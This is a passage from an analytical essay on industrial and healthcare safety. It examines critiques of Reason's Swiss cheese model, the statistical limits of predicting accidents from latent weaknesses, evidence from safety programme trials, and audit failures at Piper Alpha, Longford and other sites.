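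In 1990, a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet because a maintenance manager had fitted the wrong bolts. Reason and his co-authors later listed low stocks and poorly labelled drawers among the latent failures. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, replied that such conditions look like causes only in hindsight, if at all. A badly labelled drawer would probably have seemed trivial to anyone inspecting the store the week before the accident.

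Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's famous experiments on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But the objection doesn't depend entirely on hindsight bias. Even an unbiased investigator who looks only at accidents misses the cases where the same conditions caused no accident, just as the first plot of Challenger's O-ring damage left out the undamaged flights.

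In his reply, *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) agreed that hindsight is a bias when people use it to allocate blame, since it makes the danger seem more obvious than it was to those involved. But he considered it a virtue when the aim is prevention, because it reveals things that nobody understood at the time. This is a good defence of investigating accidents, although it helps less with finding the next pathogen, because learning from an accident and recognising a weakness before one are different skills. Hindsight can also distort prevention, for instance if a company relabels every drawer and ignores a worse problem that has not yet caused an accident.

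Documents from before the accident are better evidence. Leon Ray called Challenger's joint design "unacceptable" eight years before the launch, so the outcome can't have influenced him, but it did influence the people who later picked out his memos. To judge how much the memos should have worried NASA, one would need to know how many other engineers wrote similar warnings about parts that never failed.

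Young and colleagues suggested that investigators start well before the event and work forwards, asking what each person could see at the time. This should help, although the investigators still know the outcome. A stricter test would be to give assessors old records from units with and without accidents, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask them to identify the units that had accidents. If they did no better than chance, the records would not have supported a prediction, though they might still show faults worth repairing.

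### Weaknesses that safe organisations share

Every organisation has some poor procedures, tired staff and overdue maintenance, but most won't have a serious accident this year. Finding a latent pathogen is therefore weak evidence that an accident is coming. A worked example with invented numbers illustrates how weak this evidence is.

Suppose there are 10,000 hospital wards, and 1% of them will have a serious accident this year. Chronic understaffing affects 80% of the wards that will have an accident and 40% of the rest.

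| | Accident | No accident | All wards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understaffed | 80 | 3,960 | 4,040 | 2.0% |
| Not understaffed | 20 | 5,940 | 5,960 | 0.3% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

An investigator who visits only the 100 wards that had accidents finds understaffing in 80 of them and may feel sure that it was the cause. But an inspector who predicts an accident in every ward that is understaffed in January will be wrong about 98 times out of 100. The base rate of accidents is so low that the understaffed wards without accidents far outnumber those with them, even though understaffing affects only 40% of wards without accidents and 80% of wards with them.

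Looking for several conditions at once improves the prediction. Suppose inspectors look for five, each as common as understaffing both in wards that will have accidents and in the rest, and each independent of the others within those two groups. A ward with all five has a risk of about 24%. But inspectors who flag only these wards will miss 67 of the 100 accidents. Real weaknesses also tend to occur together, so the fifth usually adds less information than it does in this example.

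The ubiquity of latent pathogens is a very strong argument against using them to predict accidents, but a much weaker argument against fixing them. The understaffed wards have about six times the risk of the others. If understaffing causes the whole difference, ending it would prevent about 66 of the 100 accidents, even though the great majority of understaffed wards would have had no accident anyway.

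Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost. The hospitals would have to fix about 61 wards to prevent one accident. At £50,000 a ward, they would spend roughly £3 million per accident prevented, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to do so. If the fix were only to replace a missing label for £50, the total would be about £3,000, and few would object.

The weak point in this reply is its assumption that understaffing causes all 66 accidents. A badly managed ward may be short of staff and also have neglected alarms, in which case hiring more nurses would prevent fewer than 66. The table can't show how many it would prevent. Most organisations also couldn't fill in such a table themselves. A hospital group with 50 wards and the same 1% risk would average one accident every two years, far too few to compare wards with and without a condition.

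### Reason's doubts about remote causes

Reason came to share some of these worries. In his 1997 book he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place from the accident. Young and colleagues report that he went further at two aviation conferences in 2003. He said that remote factors have little specific connection to any one accident, that many systems share them, and that system managers mostly can't change them. The longer an inquiry goes on, the more of them it is likely to find. He also said that the presence of remote factors can't distinguish accidents from normal conditions, and that only factors closer to the event can.

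The overdose on the hypothetical ward shows why distance matters. The table traces it upstream, with invented but plausible entries.

| Condition behind the overdose | Hospitals that share it | Can this hospital change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two pump models in use on one ward | Some | Yes, quickly |
| Buyers don't consult ward staff | Many | Yes |
| Pressure to free beds | Nearly all | Partly |
| Tight national health budget | All | No |

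A condition that every hospital shares, such as a tight budget, doesn't help predict which hospitals will have an accident. But it may still be the best one to fix, if somebody has the power to fix it. Whether a condition is too remote or intractable to change depends partly on who is trying to change it. A regulator that required every new pump to use the same unit could remove this trap from hundreds of hospitals at once.

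Young and colleagues thought that investigators had begun to force accidents into Reason's model. Their main example was a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999. The captain had told the first officer to abandon the landing, then changed his mind about four seconds later and pulled back the thrust levers without saying so. The official report found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues argued that if the captain's act was irrational, "none of the latent failures are relevant".

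That goes too far, because better preparation for a flooded runway might have helped the crew when the aircraft landed long and aquaplaned, even if the training had nothing to do with the captain's change of mind. A weakness that did not cause an error can still matter if it makes the error harder to contain. Young and colleagues' narrower complaint, that the investigators should have tried harder to find out why he changed his mind, is fair. They thought he was under stress, almost certainly tired and perhaps panicking, and they criticised human factors research for largely neglecting emotion.

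Despite his doubts, Reason still recommended in his 1997 book removing latent pathogens in advance as the best way to make a system safer. Young and colleagues accepted this. They mainly disputed how particular accidents were explained, and they agreed that fixing the weaknesses found after accidents had made organisations safer even when those weaknesses had only a tenuous link to the accident.

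### What counts as a hole?

An organisation can't search for holes in its defences if its staff disagree about what a hole is. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* gives the full results of Perneger's questionnaire on the unlabelled drawing. The 85 respondents, most of whom worked in healthcare quality and policy, averaged 15.3 correct answers out of 23, while guessing would be expected to give 11.5. Even so, about 89% found the model useful.

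Perneger counted latent errors and unsafe acts as the two kinds of hole, but only 33% of respondents selected latent errors and only 20% selected unsafe acts. Almost everyone thought that plugging a hole would make the system safer, but only 32% thought that adding a slice would. The sample was self-selected, and Perneger decided which answers were correct. Some of the 64% who ticked "a weakness in defences against error" may have thought it covered everything. Still, people who volunteered for a quiz about the model could have been expected to do better.

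Larouzee and Le Coze see this looseness partly as a strength, because a simple picture lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss an accident together. They also quote Reason, who admitted that no standard scientific method could refute the model and explained that he never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Discussing the article on their podcast, the safety researchers Provan and Rae called this explanation "the worst excuse possible" for an academic to give.

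If people can describe any accident as a line of holes, then describing one that way is not evidence that the holes were recognisable beforehand. This objection applies to searches that rely on the Swiss cheese drawing alone. Two inspectors guided only by the drawing could come back from the same ward with quite different lists, and neither list would be a sound basis for predictions or repairs. Tripod Delta's questions are much more definite, such as whether a particular meeting took place, so researchers can compare the answers with later accidents and might find that the method fails.

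The drawing is also static. Safeguard's *pure reason* reports that Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, but the model still did not explain how defences wear away. Finding out whether a weakness is growing requires repeated measurements or a theory of drift such as Rasmussen's.

### Interactions that no list contains

In the unexpected interactions that Perrow described, each part might pass inspection, so a list of weak parts would not include the interaction itself. The safety researcher Dekker made a related criticism of the Swiss cheese model, which he thought encourages people to check components one by one and neglect the system as a whole.

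Other critics objected to the kind of causation they saw in the drawing. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, called the model "complex linear", meaning that it adds up latent pathogens and unsafe acts along a line, without allowing for causes and effects that influence each other. Leveson compared it to the domino model that H. W. Heinrich published in 1931, in which a person's background leads to a personal fault, an unsafe act, an accident and finally an injury.

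Hopkins showed that Leveson was wrong to compare Reason's model to falling dominoes. One falling domino is enough to knock over the next, whereas when one of Reason's defences fails, the next should normally stop the hazard. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but no single failure is sufficient. Larouzee and Le Coze add that the model considers the whole organisation, including senior managers, and that its critics mostly attack the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore the earlier versions. One version from 1995 had arrows running in both directions, although Reason soon abandoned it.

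Leveson made a stronger criticism when she wrote that the model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins conceded that real barriers often depend on one another, but did not blame the model for this. He may be right, but drawing barriers as separate slices doesn't encourage anyone to ask whether the same tired nurse is responsible for two of them. The earlier calculation with overloaded staff showed that ignoring this dependence can make three defences look 17 times safer than they are.

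Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that some critics had professional reputations and consulting businesses to build. Reason had a business too, a consultancy he ran with Wreathall that sold work based on their ideas. Hopkins wrote his defence for a volume in Reason's honour. None of this shows who is right about causation.

The complexity objection to prediction is hard to answer. Dekker argued that nobody can know enough about a workplace to determine its future. Hopkins agreed, but replied that prevention doesn't require such knowledge. People can remove a condition necessary for an accident without knowing whether the other necessary conditions will ever occur. If every pump uses the same unit, nobody will give an overdose by confusing milligrams with millilitres, even if the alarm and the colleague's check both fail.

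This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Two working pumps that use different units would not appear on a list of faulty equipment. Leveson's own method, STPA, can find that combination, so her criticism is an argument for a different kind of search. Any model will leave out some interactions. An organisation can prepare for those only in general ways, such as leaving enough time and spare staff to recover when something unexpected happens.

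Complexity also makes repairs harder to rank. Dekker pointed out that small, ordinary features of normal work can develop into disasters, and Hopkins accepted that catastrophes may have banal causes. A manager therefore can't assume that weaknesses that look serious, such as a leaking roof, are more dangerous than ones that look minor, such as a mislabelled drawer.

### Conditions worth fixing on present evidence

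The case for acting early is strongest when people can test a defence directly. A train's deadman pedal should stop the train if the driver collapses. After a fatal train accident at Waterfall in Australia, an inquiry found that the weight of an unconscious driver's legs could hold the pedal in position, so the train would keep going. Some drivers, though not the one at Waterfall, had also been wedging the pedal with a flagpole.

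Testing the pedal with a heavy pair of legs, or spending an afternoon asking drivers how they used it, would have shown before the accident that a device meant to stop trains could not be relied on to do so. That is sufficient reason to replace it, even though neither check would have predicted which train would crash or when.

Error traps can be tested in the same way. The hypothetical hospital could ask ten nurses to set both pumps for a written prescription with no patient attached. If four keyed in the wrong number, the trap would be real even if no overdose ever followed. Ten correct entries would be less informative, because if nurses make the mistake one time in ten, all ten would still get it right 35% of the time, and they might be more careful than usual on a quiet afternoon.

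The other requirement is that somebody can act on the result. Aerossurance's *James Reason's 12 Principles of Error Management* summarises a 2003 book in which Reason and Hobbs described the task as "managing the manageable". They thought people can manage situations and even systems, but not human nature. Hopkins used a similar rule to choose among the endless conditions without which an accident would not have happened: a safety manager should look for those within somebody's control. An injured worker would have been safe from the accident by staying at home, for example, but knowing that doesn't help the safety manager.

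Problems with a pump or a pedal are easy to recognise because anyone can see a wrong number or a moving train. No equivalent test exists for schedule pressure or a senior doctor whom nobody dares to contradict. Managers can survey staff, watch them work and stage an emergency, but they must then judge whether the conditions they find are dangerous or merely unpleasant. The more recognising a pathogen depends on that judgement, the more managers need evidence from other organisations that removing similar conditions has reduced harm.

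## Does finding and removing them reduce harm?

Many studies count the weaknesses an organisation found, but far fewer check whether anyone was safer after the fixes. Two that tried, one at an Australian airline and one in Dutch operating theatres, compared a workplace that looked for weaknesses and fixed them with a similar workplace that did not.

### INDICATE at a regional airline

In the mid-1990s, Graham Edkins tested a programme called INDICATE (Identifying Needed Defences In the Civil Aviation Transport Environment) at an Australian regional airline with two main bases. According to an interim paper from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, INDICATE concentrated on weak defences because other latent pathogens are hard to recognise before an accident. For example, staff can check whether a fire extinguisher is within reach, but they may not know whether a management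 decision will cause trouble in two years.

At one base, staff met in groups of six to eight and named hazards to passengers. They then listed the defences against each hazard, judged whether those defences worked, and proposed repairs. Ground staff, for example, said they were badly prepared for an emergency such as an engine fire. They didn't know how to use the fire extinguishers correctly, and some of their vehicles had none. Both bases got a confidential form for reporting hazards, but only the first also got regular safety meetings with management and a safety manager staff could confide in.

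The results appear in a review by the Institute for Work & Health, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health & Safety Management Systems*. According to the review, the trial lasted eight months, whereas the plan in the ATSB paper was for six. The first base had 81 employees and the second had 72.

| Measure | Base with INDICATE | Comparison base |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture score (25 is best, 125 worst) | 58 before, 45 after | 69 before, 92 after |
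| How dangerous staff thought common hazards were | 140 before, 92 after | 140 before, 120 after |
| How likely staff thought those hazards were | 76 before, 44 after | 76 before, 68 after |
| Hazard reports during the trial | 48 | 9 |
| Actions taken on hazards | 13 | Apparently none |

The last two rows are the most persuasive because they record what people did rather than how they felt. Staff at both bases could report hazards confidentially, but those at the INDICATE base reported far more, and the airline acted on some of what it learned.

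The attitude scores are harder to interpret. Edkins counted it as a success that staff came to see hazards as less dangerous and less likely. The staff may have been right if the repairs had made the airline safer, but a programme that merely reassured them would have produced the same change. A search that uncovers hidden weaknesses could just as reasonably make people more worried.

The gap between the two bases' culture scores widened by 36 points, and 23 of those points came from a decline at the comparison base. The review calls this decline slight, although it covers almost a quarter of the scale. Something seems to have gone wrong at that base, possibly for reasons unrelated to the lack of INDICATE. The two bases' scores also differed significantly before the trial began. Edkins had developed the programme he was evaluating, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety management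 making it fit* (2002). The trial did not measure whether the airline had fewer accidents or injuries.

### Latent pathogens in Dutch operating theatres

The second trial came closer to measuring harm. In *Patient safety in the operating room*, van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues (2012) gave their LOTICS questionnaire to operating theatre staff at two Dutch university hospitals. One hospital then tried to improve equipment, training and staffing, the three factors that worried its staff most. The other made no such effort. About a year and a half later, staff at both hospitals filled in the questionnaire again.

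The first hospital standardised its anaesthetic and surgical equipment, replaced old devices, bought missing items and trained everyone to use them. To keep its nurses, it gave them more say in decisions and more control over their work, and it qualified more trainees. It also introduced electronic incident reporting, with a monthly newsletter about what staff had reported and what the hospital had done in response.

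The table shows the average scores of the people who answered both times, 62 at the first hospital and 40 at the second. The first four rows use a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better. The last row uses a scale from 1 to 6, where higher means staff thought incidents were more frequent.

| Factor | Hospital that made changes | Comparison hospital | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 2.60 to 2.73 | 2.51 to 2.50 | Yes |
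| Staffing | 2.70 to 2.81 | 2.72 to 2.58 | Yes |
| Training | 2.72 to 2.80 | 2.77 to 2.74 | No |
| Communication | 2.48 to 2.35 | 2.54 to 2.54 | No |
| Perceived incidents | 3.93 to 3.53 | 3.96 to 3.88 | Yes |

These changes are small. As at the airline, more than half the difference in staffing came from the comparison group getting worse. Van Beuzekom and colleagues suggest that the training did not help more because it taught people to use new equipment without changing how the hospital organised training. If they are right, the training removed a symptom but left the latent pathogen in place.

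Reported incidents rose from 250 in the year before the changes to 629 in the year after. Staff thought incidents had become less frequent, so the rise probably reflects the new reporting system. The share of incidents with technical causes, such as faulty equipment, fell from 8.8% to 3.7%. Van Beuzekom and colleagues took this as a sign that the new equipment had worked.

The percentages correspond to about 22 reported technical incidents before the changes and 23 after, so the number did not fall. But if staff became equally keen to report every kind of incident, there should have been about 55 technical reports in the second year, which would mean the hospital prevented more than half of these incidents. Staff may instead have been reporting broken equipment all along, and the new system may mainly have encouraged them to admit their own mistakes. In that case, equipment caused about as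 many incidents as before. A log of equipment failures kept by technicians would have helped to show which explanation was right.

Both trials also have trouble separating the programme's effect from other changes in the workplace, and more questionnaires would not solve this. The Dutch analysis treated 102 members of staff as separate observations, but they worked in only two hospitals. If one hospital got a better head of surgery that year, everybody there might have given better answers. Researchers would need many hospitals, preferably assigned to the programme at random, to rule out such explanations. Neither trial counted deaths or injuries among patients or passengers.

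### Do poor scores go with more accidents?

In a cheaper kind of study, researchers make no repairs and check whether organisations with poor scores have more accidents. If they don't, there is less reason to think that improving the scores will prevent accidents.

Developers often describe their questionnaires as validated. Van Beuzekom and colleagues write that LOTICS has passed tests of whether answers about the same factor agree, whether the questions cover the right subjects, and whether scores differ between workplaces. A questionnaire could pass all three without predicting harm. At the start of the Dutch trial, the first hospital scored significantly worse than the second on communication, planning and training, yet staff at the two hospitals gave almost identical ratings for how often incidents occurred. Two hospitals are too few to disprove a connection between scores and incidents,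 but this comparison doesn't support one.

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) describes a larger test at hazardous European sites. In the 1990s, Hurst and colleagues used a standard audit tool to score the components of each site's safety management. The scores predicted neither injuries that kept people off work nor leaks of dangerous material. This result doesn't refute Tripod Delta's eleven failure types, because the audit used a different tool. But it does mean that drawing categories from accident reports is not enough reason to assume that such scores track accidents.

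There is more research on safety climate, meaning how much priority staff currently think their employer gives to safety. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies and found that a work group's climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than the other factors they examined. A poor climate may lead to injuries, but injuries may also lower climate ratings, since a nurse who saw a colleague get hurt last month will probably rate her managers lower this month.

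In *Safety climate and injuries* (2010), Beus and colleagues examined both whether safety climate predicts injuries and whether injuries predict safety climate. They found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of climate.

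Even when climate is measured before the injuries, it can predict them without causing them. If the work at a depot is unusually dangerous, several people might get hurt in the first year, the survey that winter might show a poor climate, and several more people might get hurt in the second year. The dangerous work would have caused both the poor survey result and the second year's injuries. To rule this out, researchers have to compare workplaces that had similar injury rates before the survey.

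Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a survey of staff at almost every US nuclear plant with measures of each plant's performance. Plants with better survey results tended to perform better in the same year, but the evidence for the following year was more tentative. To serve as a warning, a survey has to predict later performance, because managers already know how their plant is performing this year.

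Managers can improve safety climate scores. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* reports a field experiment with 520 employees in five health-care organisations. After the programme, the groups that took part had significantly higher climate and safety behaviour scores than the comparison group. It remains uncertain whether raising these scores reduces injuries.

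### Evidence from injuries and costs

Some studies count injuries or their cost, but most of them evaluate whole safety management systems. Finding and fixing hazards is only one part of such a system, so it is hard to tell which part produced the result.

The Institute for Work & Health describes a teaching hospital in Manitoba that built a database to help it identify hazards and decide where to act. The hospital estimated that it had saved almost $2.9 million. Between 1990 and 1995, its rate for workers' compensation insurance fell by 23%, more than the decline across the health-care industry. This comparison makes the case fairly good evidence, but the reviewers wanted to know whether the rate was already falling before the database was built. Insurance rates can also fall because people make fewer claims for the same injuries.

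An Australian local council's rate fell from 4.0% of its wage bill to 1.9% in three years. The council had also introduced new quality and environmental systems, and it was cutting and reorganising its workforce at the time, which could have changed how many people did dangerous jobs.

Thomas found 37 relevant studies across all industries. Only 19 used objective measures, such as accident rates or observed behaviour. The other 18 relied on what people said about safety, often in the same questionnaire that asked about their managers. A cheerful employee may rate both highly, which creates a correlation even if the managers have no effect on safety. Researchers randomly assigned workplaces or people in only one of the 37 studies, and that study did not measure whether safety improved.

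Two of the studies using objective data, one in manufacturing and one in chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified safety management system. This is encouraging, but well-run companies may be both safer and more likely to seek certification. Thomas nevertheless concluded that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary injuries but much too confident for disasters, on which he found only four studies with objective data from high-risk industries, and their findings differed on what mattered.

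### Why nobody can simply count disasters

The ATSB paper on INDICATE points out that accidents are too rare to be a reliable measure of an airline's safety.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 sites, each site has a one in a thousand chance of a disaster in any year. Half of the sites adopt a programme that halves their risk. The table shows what researchers could expect to see after ten years, both in this case and if the programme had no effect.

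| Which sites have had a disaster? | Programme halves the risk | Programme does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Only sites without the programme | 31% | 24% |
| Only sites with the programme | 13% | 24% |
| Some of each | 9% | 15% |

Over ten years at 100 sites, the most likely result is that no site has a disaster. Disasters only at sites outside the programme would look like success. This has a 31% chance of happening if the programme works and a 24% chance if it doesn't, so researchers would learn almost nothing about whether it works. There is also a 13% chance that an excellent programme would look harmful.

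Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of site-years that each group needs:

7.85 × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (first rate − second rate)²

The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the study would need about 47,000 site-years in each group. With 50 sites in each, that would take about 940 years, and the sites without the programme would have had about 47 disasters by then.

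Using the industry's past record instead of a comparison group is quicker, but still too slow. If the old rate was one disaster per thousand site-years, 3,000 site-years without one would have only a 5% chance of happening by luck. The programme's 50 sites would need 60 years to accumulate that many site-years. Even if the programme halved the risk, they would have only a 22% chance of getting through those years without a disaster.

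If each site averaged one minor injury a year and the programme halved that rate, 47 site-years in each group would be enough, so the same 100 sites could finish the study in a year. This is a good reason to count minor injuries, provided that whatever prevents them also prevents disasters.

### Do minor injuries and disasters have the same causes?

The idea that finding and removing them reduces harm goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who also created the domino model. In the 1930s, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If all three have the same causes, an organisation can prevent major injuries by removing the causes of the more common events.

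Critics argue that this has misled companies. One told Safety+Health, in *Examining the foundation*, that some companies with award-winning low injury rates had suffered some of the worst catastrophes of the previous ten years. MITRE's *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021) makes a similar point about Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, describing attention to personal safety but a lack of focus on systemic risk. These cases show that companies with low injury rates can still have disasters, but they leave out the companies with low injury rates that had none.

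Elliott and colleagues avoided this selection problem by studying a range of US industries. Thomas reports that they found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare disasters, and he considers the study one of the most important in his review. It is evidence against using injury rates as a substitute for measuring disaster risk. But a study of rare events can easily miss a modest relationship, and Thomas acknowledges that results in high-risk industries may be unclear because measurement is difficult.

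The triangle has some support when the serious event is a death at work. ISHN's *The safety triangle* interviews a researcher who examined whether near misses and less severe injuries affect the number of deaths that follow. Its headline calls the triangle "a useful yet complicated theory". The support may not extend to disasters. A loose handrail can cause both a bruise and a fatal fall, but boric acid corroded the reactor head at Davis-Besse for years without hurting anyone.

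Total injury rates are a particularly poor guide because most of the injuries counted are cuts and sprains. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues argue that their number obscures what companies could learn about serious injuries and deaths. On the hypothetical ward, a new lifting device might halve the nurses' back injuries and greatly improve the hospital's safety figures, even though the two pump models were still side by side.

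Accident precursors are a better substitute because they are events that can lead to the disaster. The hospital could count how often someone keys the wrong rate into a pump, including errors that a colleague catches. If the count falls from 40 a year to 2 after the hospital standardises its pumps, overdoses from this cause should also fall, as long as the alarm and the second check still work as well as before. An oil company could count small leaks for the same reason. The value of these counts depends on how well people understand what leads to the disaster, and the counts don't measure the risk of disasters that would happen some other way.

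### How good is the evidence?

The evidence becomes weaker at each step from finding a weakness to preventing a disaster.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Searches find real weaknesses | Specific faults that others can check, such as missing extinguishers or drug kits | Strong |
| Organisations fix what they find | Repairs after INDICATE and the Cincinnati simulations, but patchy follow-up elsewhere | Moderate |
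| The fixes reduce minor harm | Lower injury rates and insurance costs, mostly without random assignment | Weak to moderate |
| The fixes prevent disasters | Reasoning about causes, with hardly any direct tests | Weak |

The grade for disasters is low partly because their prevention is hard to measure. ITF's *Safety Management Systems* also says that benefits are hard to demonstrate because relevant statistics are lacking. A programme that prevents disasters and one that doesn't would usually have the same disaster record for decades, so the lack of proof is only slight evidence that these programmes fail.

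The lack of trials matters less for a fix that people can test directly, such as replacing the hospital's mixed pumps with a single model. A workshop on speaking up is harder to test because it works only if people behave differently months later, when a senior doctor is about to make a mistake. Managers who choose the workshop should expect to measure its effect, and they have less reason to feel safe until they do.

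## Do audits find them?

In an audit, people independent of the work systematically examine an organisation against stated criteria. Large companies in hazardous industries routinely audit their safety management, and these audits sometimes find latent pathogens. But several of the worst industrial accidents happened at sites that auditors had visited, and the later inquiries describe in some detail how the audits failed.

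### The fire pumps on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. Its fire pumps could start automatically and spread seawater over a fire, but a sudden start could injure a diver near the intakes, so staff switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the sea. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). Staff on other platforms switched theirs to manual only when divers were working close to the intakes.

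In 1983, auditors who reviewed the platform's fire protection recommended that Occidental end this practice. The pumps were still on manual on the night of 6 July 1988, when leaking gas condensate exploded and set the platform on fire. Smoke and flames kept the crew away from the pumps, and the platform's own system put no water on the fires. The disaster killed 167 people.

Working pumps might not have saved the people on Piper Alpha. The spray nozzles often blocked with scale, and the first explosion may have damaged the pipes. Water could not have put out the oil fires, although it might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent or delay their rupture, which destroyed the platform. Still, the auditors had found a latent pathogen five years before the disaster. Oil & Gas Journal (1990), reporting on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, described the practice with the pumps as peculiar to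 Piper Alpha, so comparing the platform with others would have given auditors enough reason to question it.

The audits did less well with the platform's permits to work, which were supposed to show everyone which equipment was out of service. The night shift probably restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance staff had removed its relief valve. Separate permits covered the pump and the valve, and the safety office filed suspended permits by trade rather than by location. A fatal accident ten months earlier had already exposed faults in the permits and in the handover between shifts.

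According to Oil & Gas Journal, Occidental took the lack of complaints about the permits as a sign that all was well. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process safety thirty years after Piper Alpha disaster* adds that Cullen criticised the company's regular safety audits as ineffective. An auditor who asked to see signed permits would have found plenty, but would have learned more by picking an out-of-service pump and asking the night shift to find every permit that affected it.

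### The missing study at Longford

Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, exploded on 25 September 1998. Two workers died, eight were injured, and homes and factories across the state went without gas for weeks. Only months earlier, a corporate audit had reported that the safety system was in good order. *Lessons from Longford* (Hopkins, 2000) counts poor auditing among the causes.

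The explosion began with a vessel that warm oil normally kept at about 100°C. That morning the oil pumps stopped, and the vessel cooled to perhaps −48°C, cold enough to make its steel brittle. Hours later, operators restarted a pump, and the hot oil cracked the vessel open. Neither they nor their supervisors knew of this danger. The judge who later sentenced Esso said that only one man there had recognised it, a maintenance fitter who had learned about it in the navy and left just before the explosion.

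Esso had a method that would very likely have revealed the danger, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section and uses guide words such as "no flow" and "low temperatures" to ask what could go wrong. The Victorian coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* reports that Esso did HAZOPs of Gas Plants 2 and 3 but never of Gas Plant 1, the oldest, where the explosion happened. The company budgeted for a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident found no satisfactory explanation for why it never took place.

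Other checks had relied on that study. When Esso assessed the risks of Gas Plant 1 in 1994, the assessors concentrated on mechanical failures and operators' errors because they expected the HAZOP to deal with the process itself. The next assessment was due in 1997, but in 1996 Esso replaced its three-year cycle for the riskiest sites with a five-year cycle for all sites. That moved the assessment to 1999, the year after the explosion.

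An auditor could have found all this in the documents, by comparing the studies that Esso's rules required with those it had done. Esso had budgeted for the same study four years in a row, which is much like repeatedly renewing a waiver. An out-of-date manual also instructed operators to shut down part of the plant if the oil stopped flowing, but the documents that had replaced it didn't cover this. A more suspicious reading of the paperwork at Longford would have been very useful, even though auditors are often criticised for reading too much of it.

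Other signs were visible only in the plant. The oil flow had also stopped on 28 August, four weeks before the explosion, but nobody reported it because staff rarely reported disturbances that caused no injury or damage. Alarms sounded in the control room so often that operators found them a nuisance. An auditor who spent a shift there would have heard the alarms, but would have needed some engineering knowledge to worry about them. An operator who had let liquid build up to a high level the night before the explosion told the Royal Commission that he saw no danger in it.

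### Checking that a defence exists

In November 2014, a leak of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, killed four workers at an insecticide plant. *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) reports that external auditors had examined the plant's gas detectors in 2007 and recorded that they met the requirements simply because the plant had some. The auditors did not check whether the detectors could protect anyone. During the leak the detectors raised an alarm, but the plant had set the alarm level above the limit in the relevant standard, and the warnings did not reach the staff.

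Between that audit and the accident, the plant had one more external audit and six of its own. None identified or effectively corrected its long-standing faults. The plant's own audits from 2012 to 2014 lasted five times as long as an external one, which suggests extra time doesn't help much if auditors spend it on the same questions.

Allford's *The process safety audit* describes two accidents in 2005 after which investigators found the same habit. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel concluded that BP's audits had focused on legal compliance rather than on whether its systems produced safe results. After the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the British safety regulator found that auditors had checked whether systems were in place but not whether anyone used them.

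Auditors may rely on documents as much because of how audits work as because of laziness. Bjelle and Sydnes, in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, studied Norwegian companies that managed safety largely through workers' experience, with little written down. The external auditors looked mainly at formal documents and gathered most of their evidence above the operational level. Documents are easier to copy into a file than an experienced operator's judgement, and easier to defend if someone disputes a finding.

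The table below applies the difference to the hypothetical hospital with two models of infusion pump.

| Defence | Question about existence | Test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pump alarm | Does every pump have one? | Key 5 into an old pump with no patient attached and see if it sounds |
| Colleague's check | Is there a written procedure? | Visit at night and see who checks when an emergency takes the colleague away |
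| Training | Has every nurse signed the training record? | Ask nurses to set both models for the same prescription |
| Near-miss reports | Is there a reporting form? | Ask staff about recent near misses, then look for them in the records |

The hospital could have passed every question in the middle column on the morning of the overdose. The tests in the right-hand column take longer, but an auditor could complete most of them in one night. The Line Operations Safety Audit avoids this problem because, despite its name, it is structured observation of normal flights.

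### Criteria, scores and comfort

Auditors compare an organisation with criteria written in advance. This makes their findings easier to defend and lets a company compare its sites. It also means they can miss a weakness nobody thought of when writing the criteria, such as two good pumps that use different units. An Australian commission on workplace safety complained in 2001 that audit tools took a "one size fits all" approach and directed attention to tangible hazards at the expense of latent, long-term risks to health.

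Audit scores can also hide serious hazards. Suppose auditors ask 40 equally weighted questions at two hospitals. One hospital fails only the question about mixed pumps and scores 97.5%. The other has ten forms out of date and scores 75%, although its pumps are all the same. A manager who sees only the scores will send help to the wrong hospital. This problem makes it less surprising that, in the earlier finding by Hurst and colleagues, audit scores at hazardous European sites predicted neither injuries nor leaks.

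Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe argued in 2011 that safety auditing had become a ritual. Allford lists weaknesses they identified, including paperwork produced for its own sake, problems with scoring, and auditors who lack independence or competence. When a site's bonus depends on its audit score, as Allford says it often does, people have a reason to argue about the score instead of the hazards.

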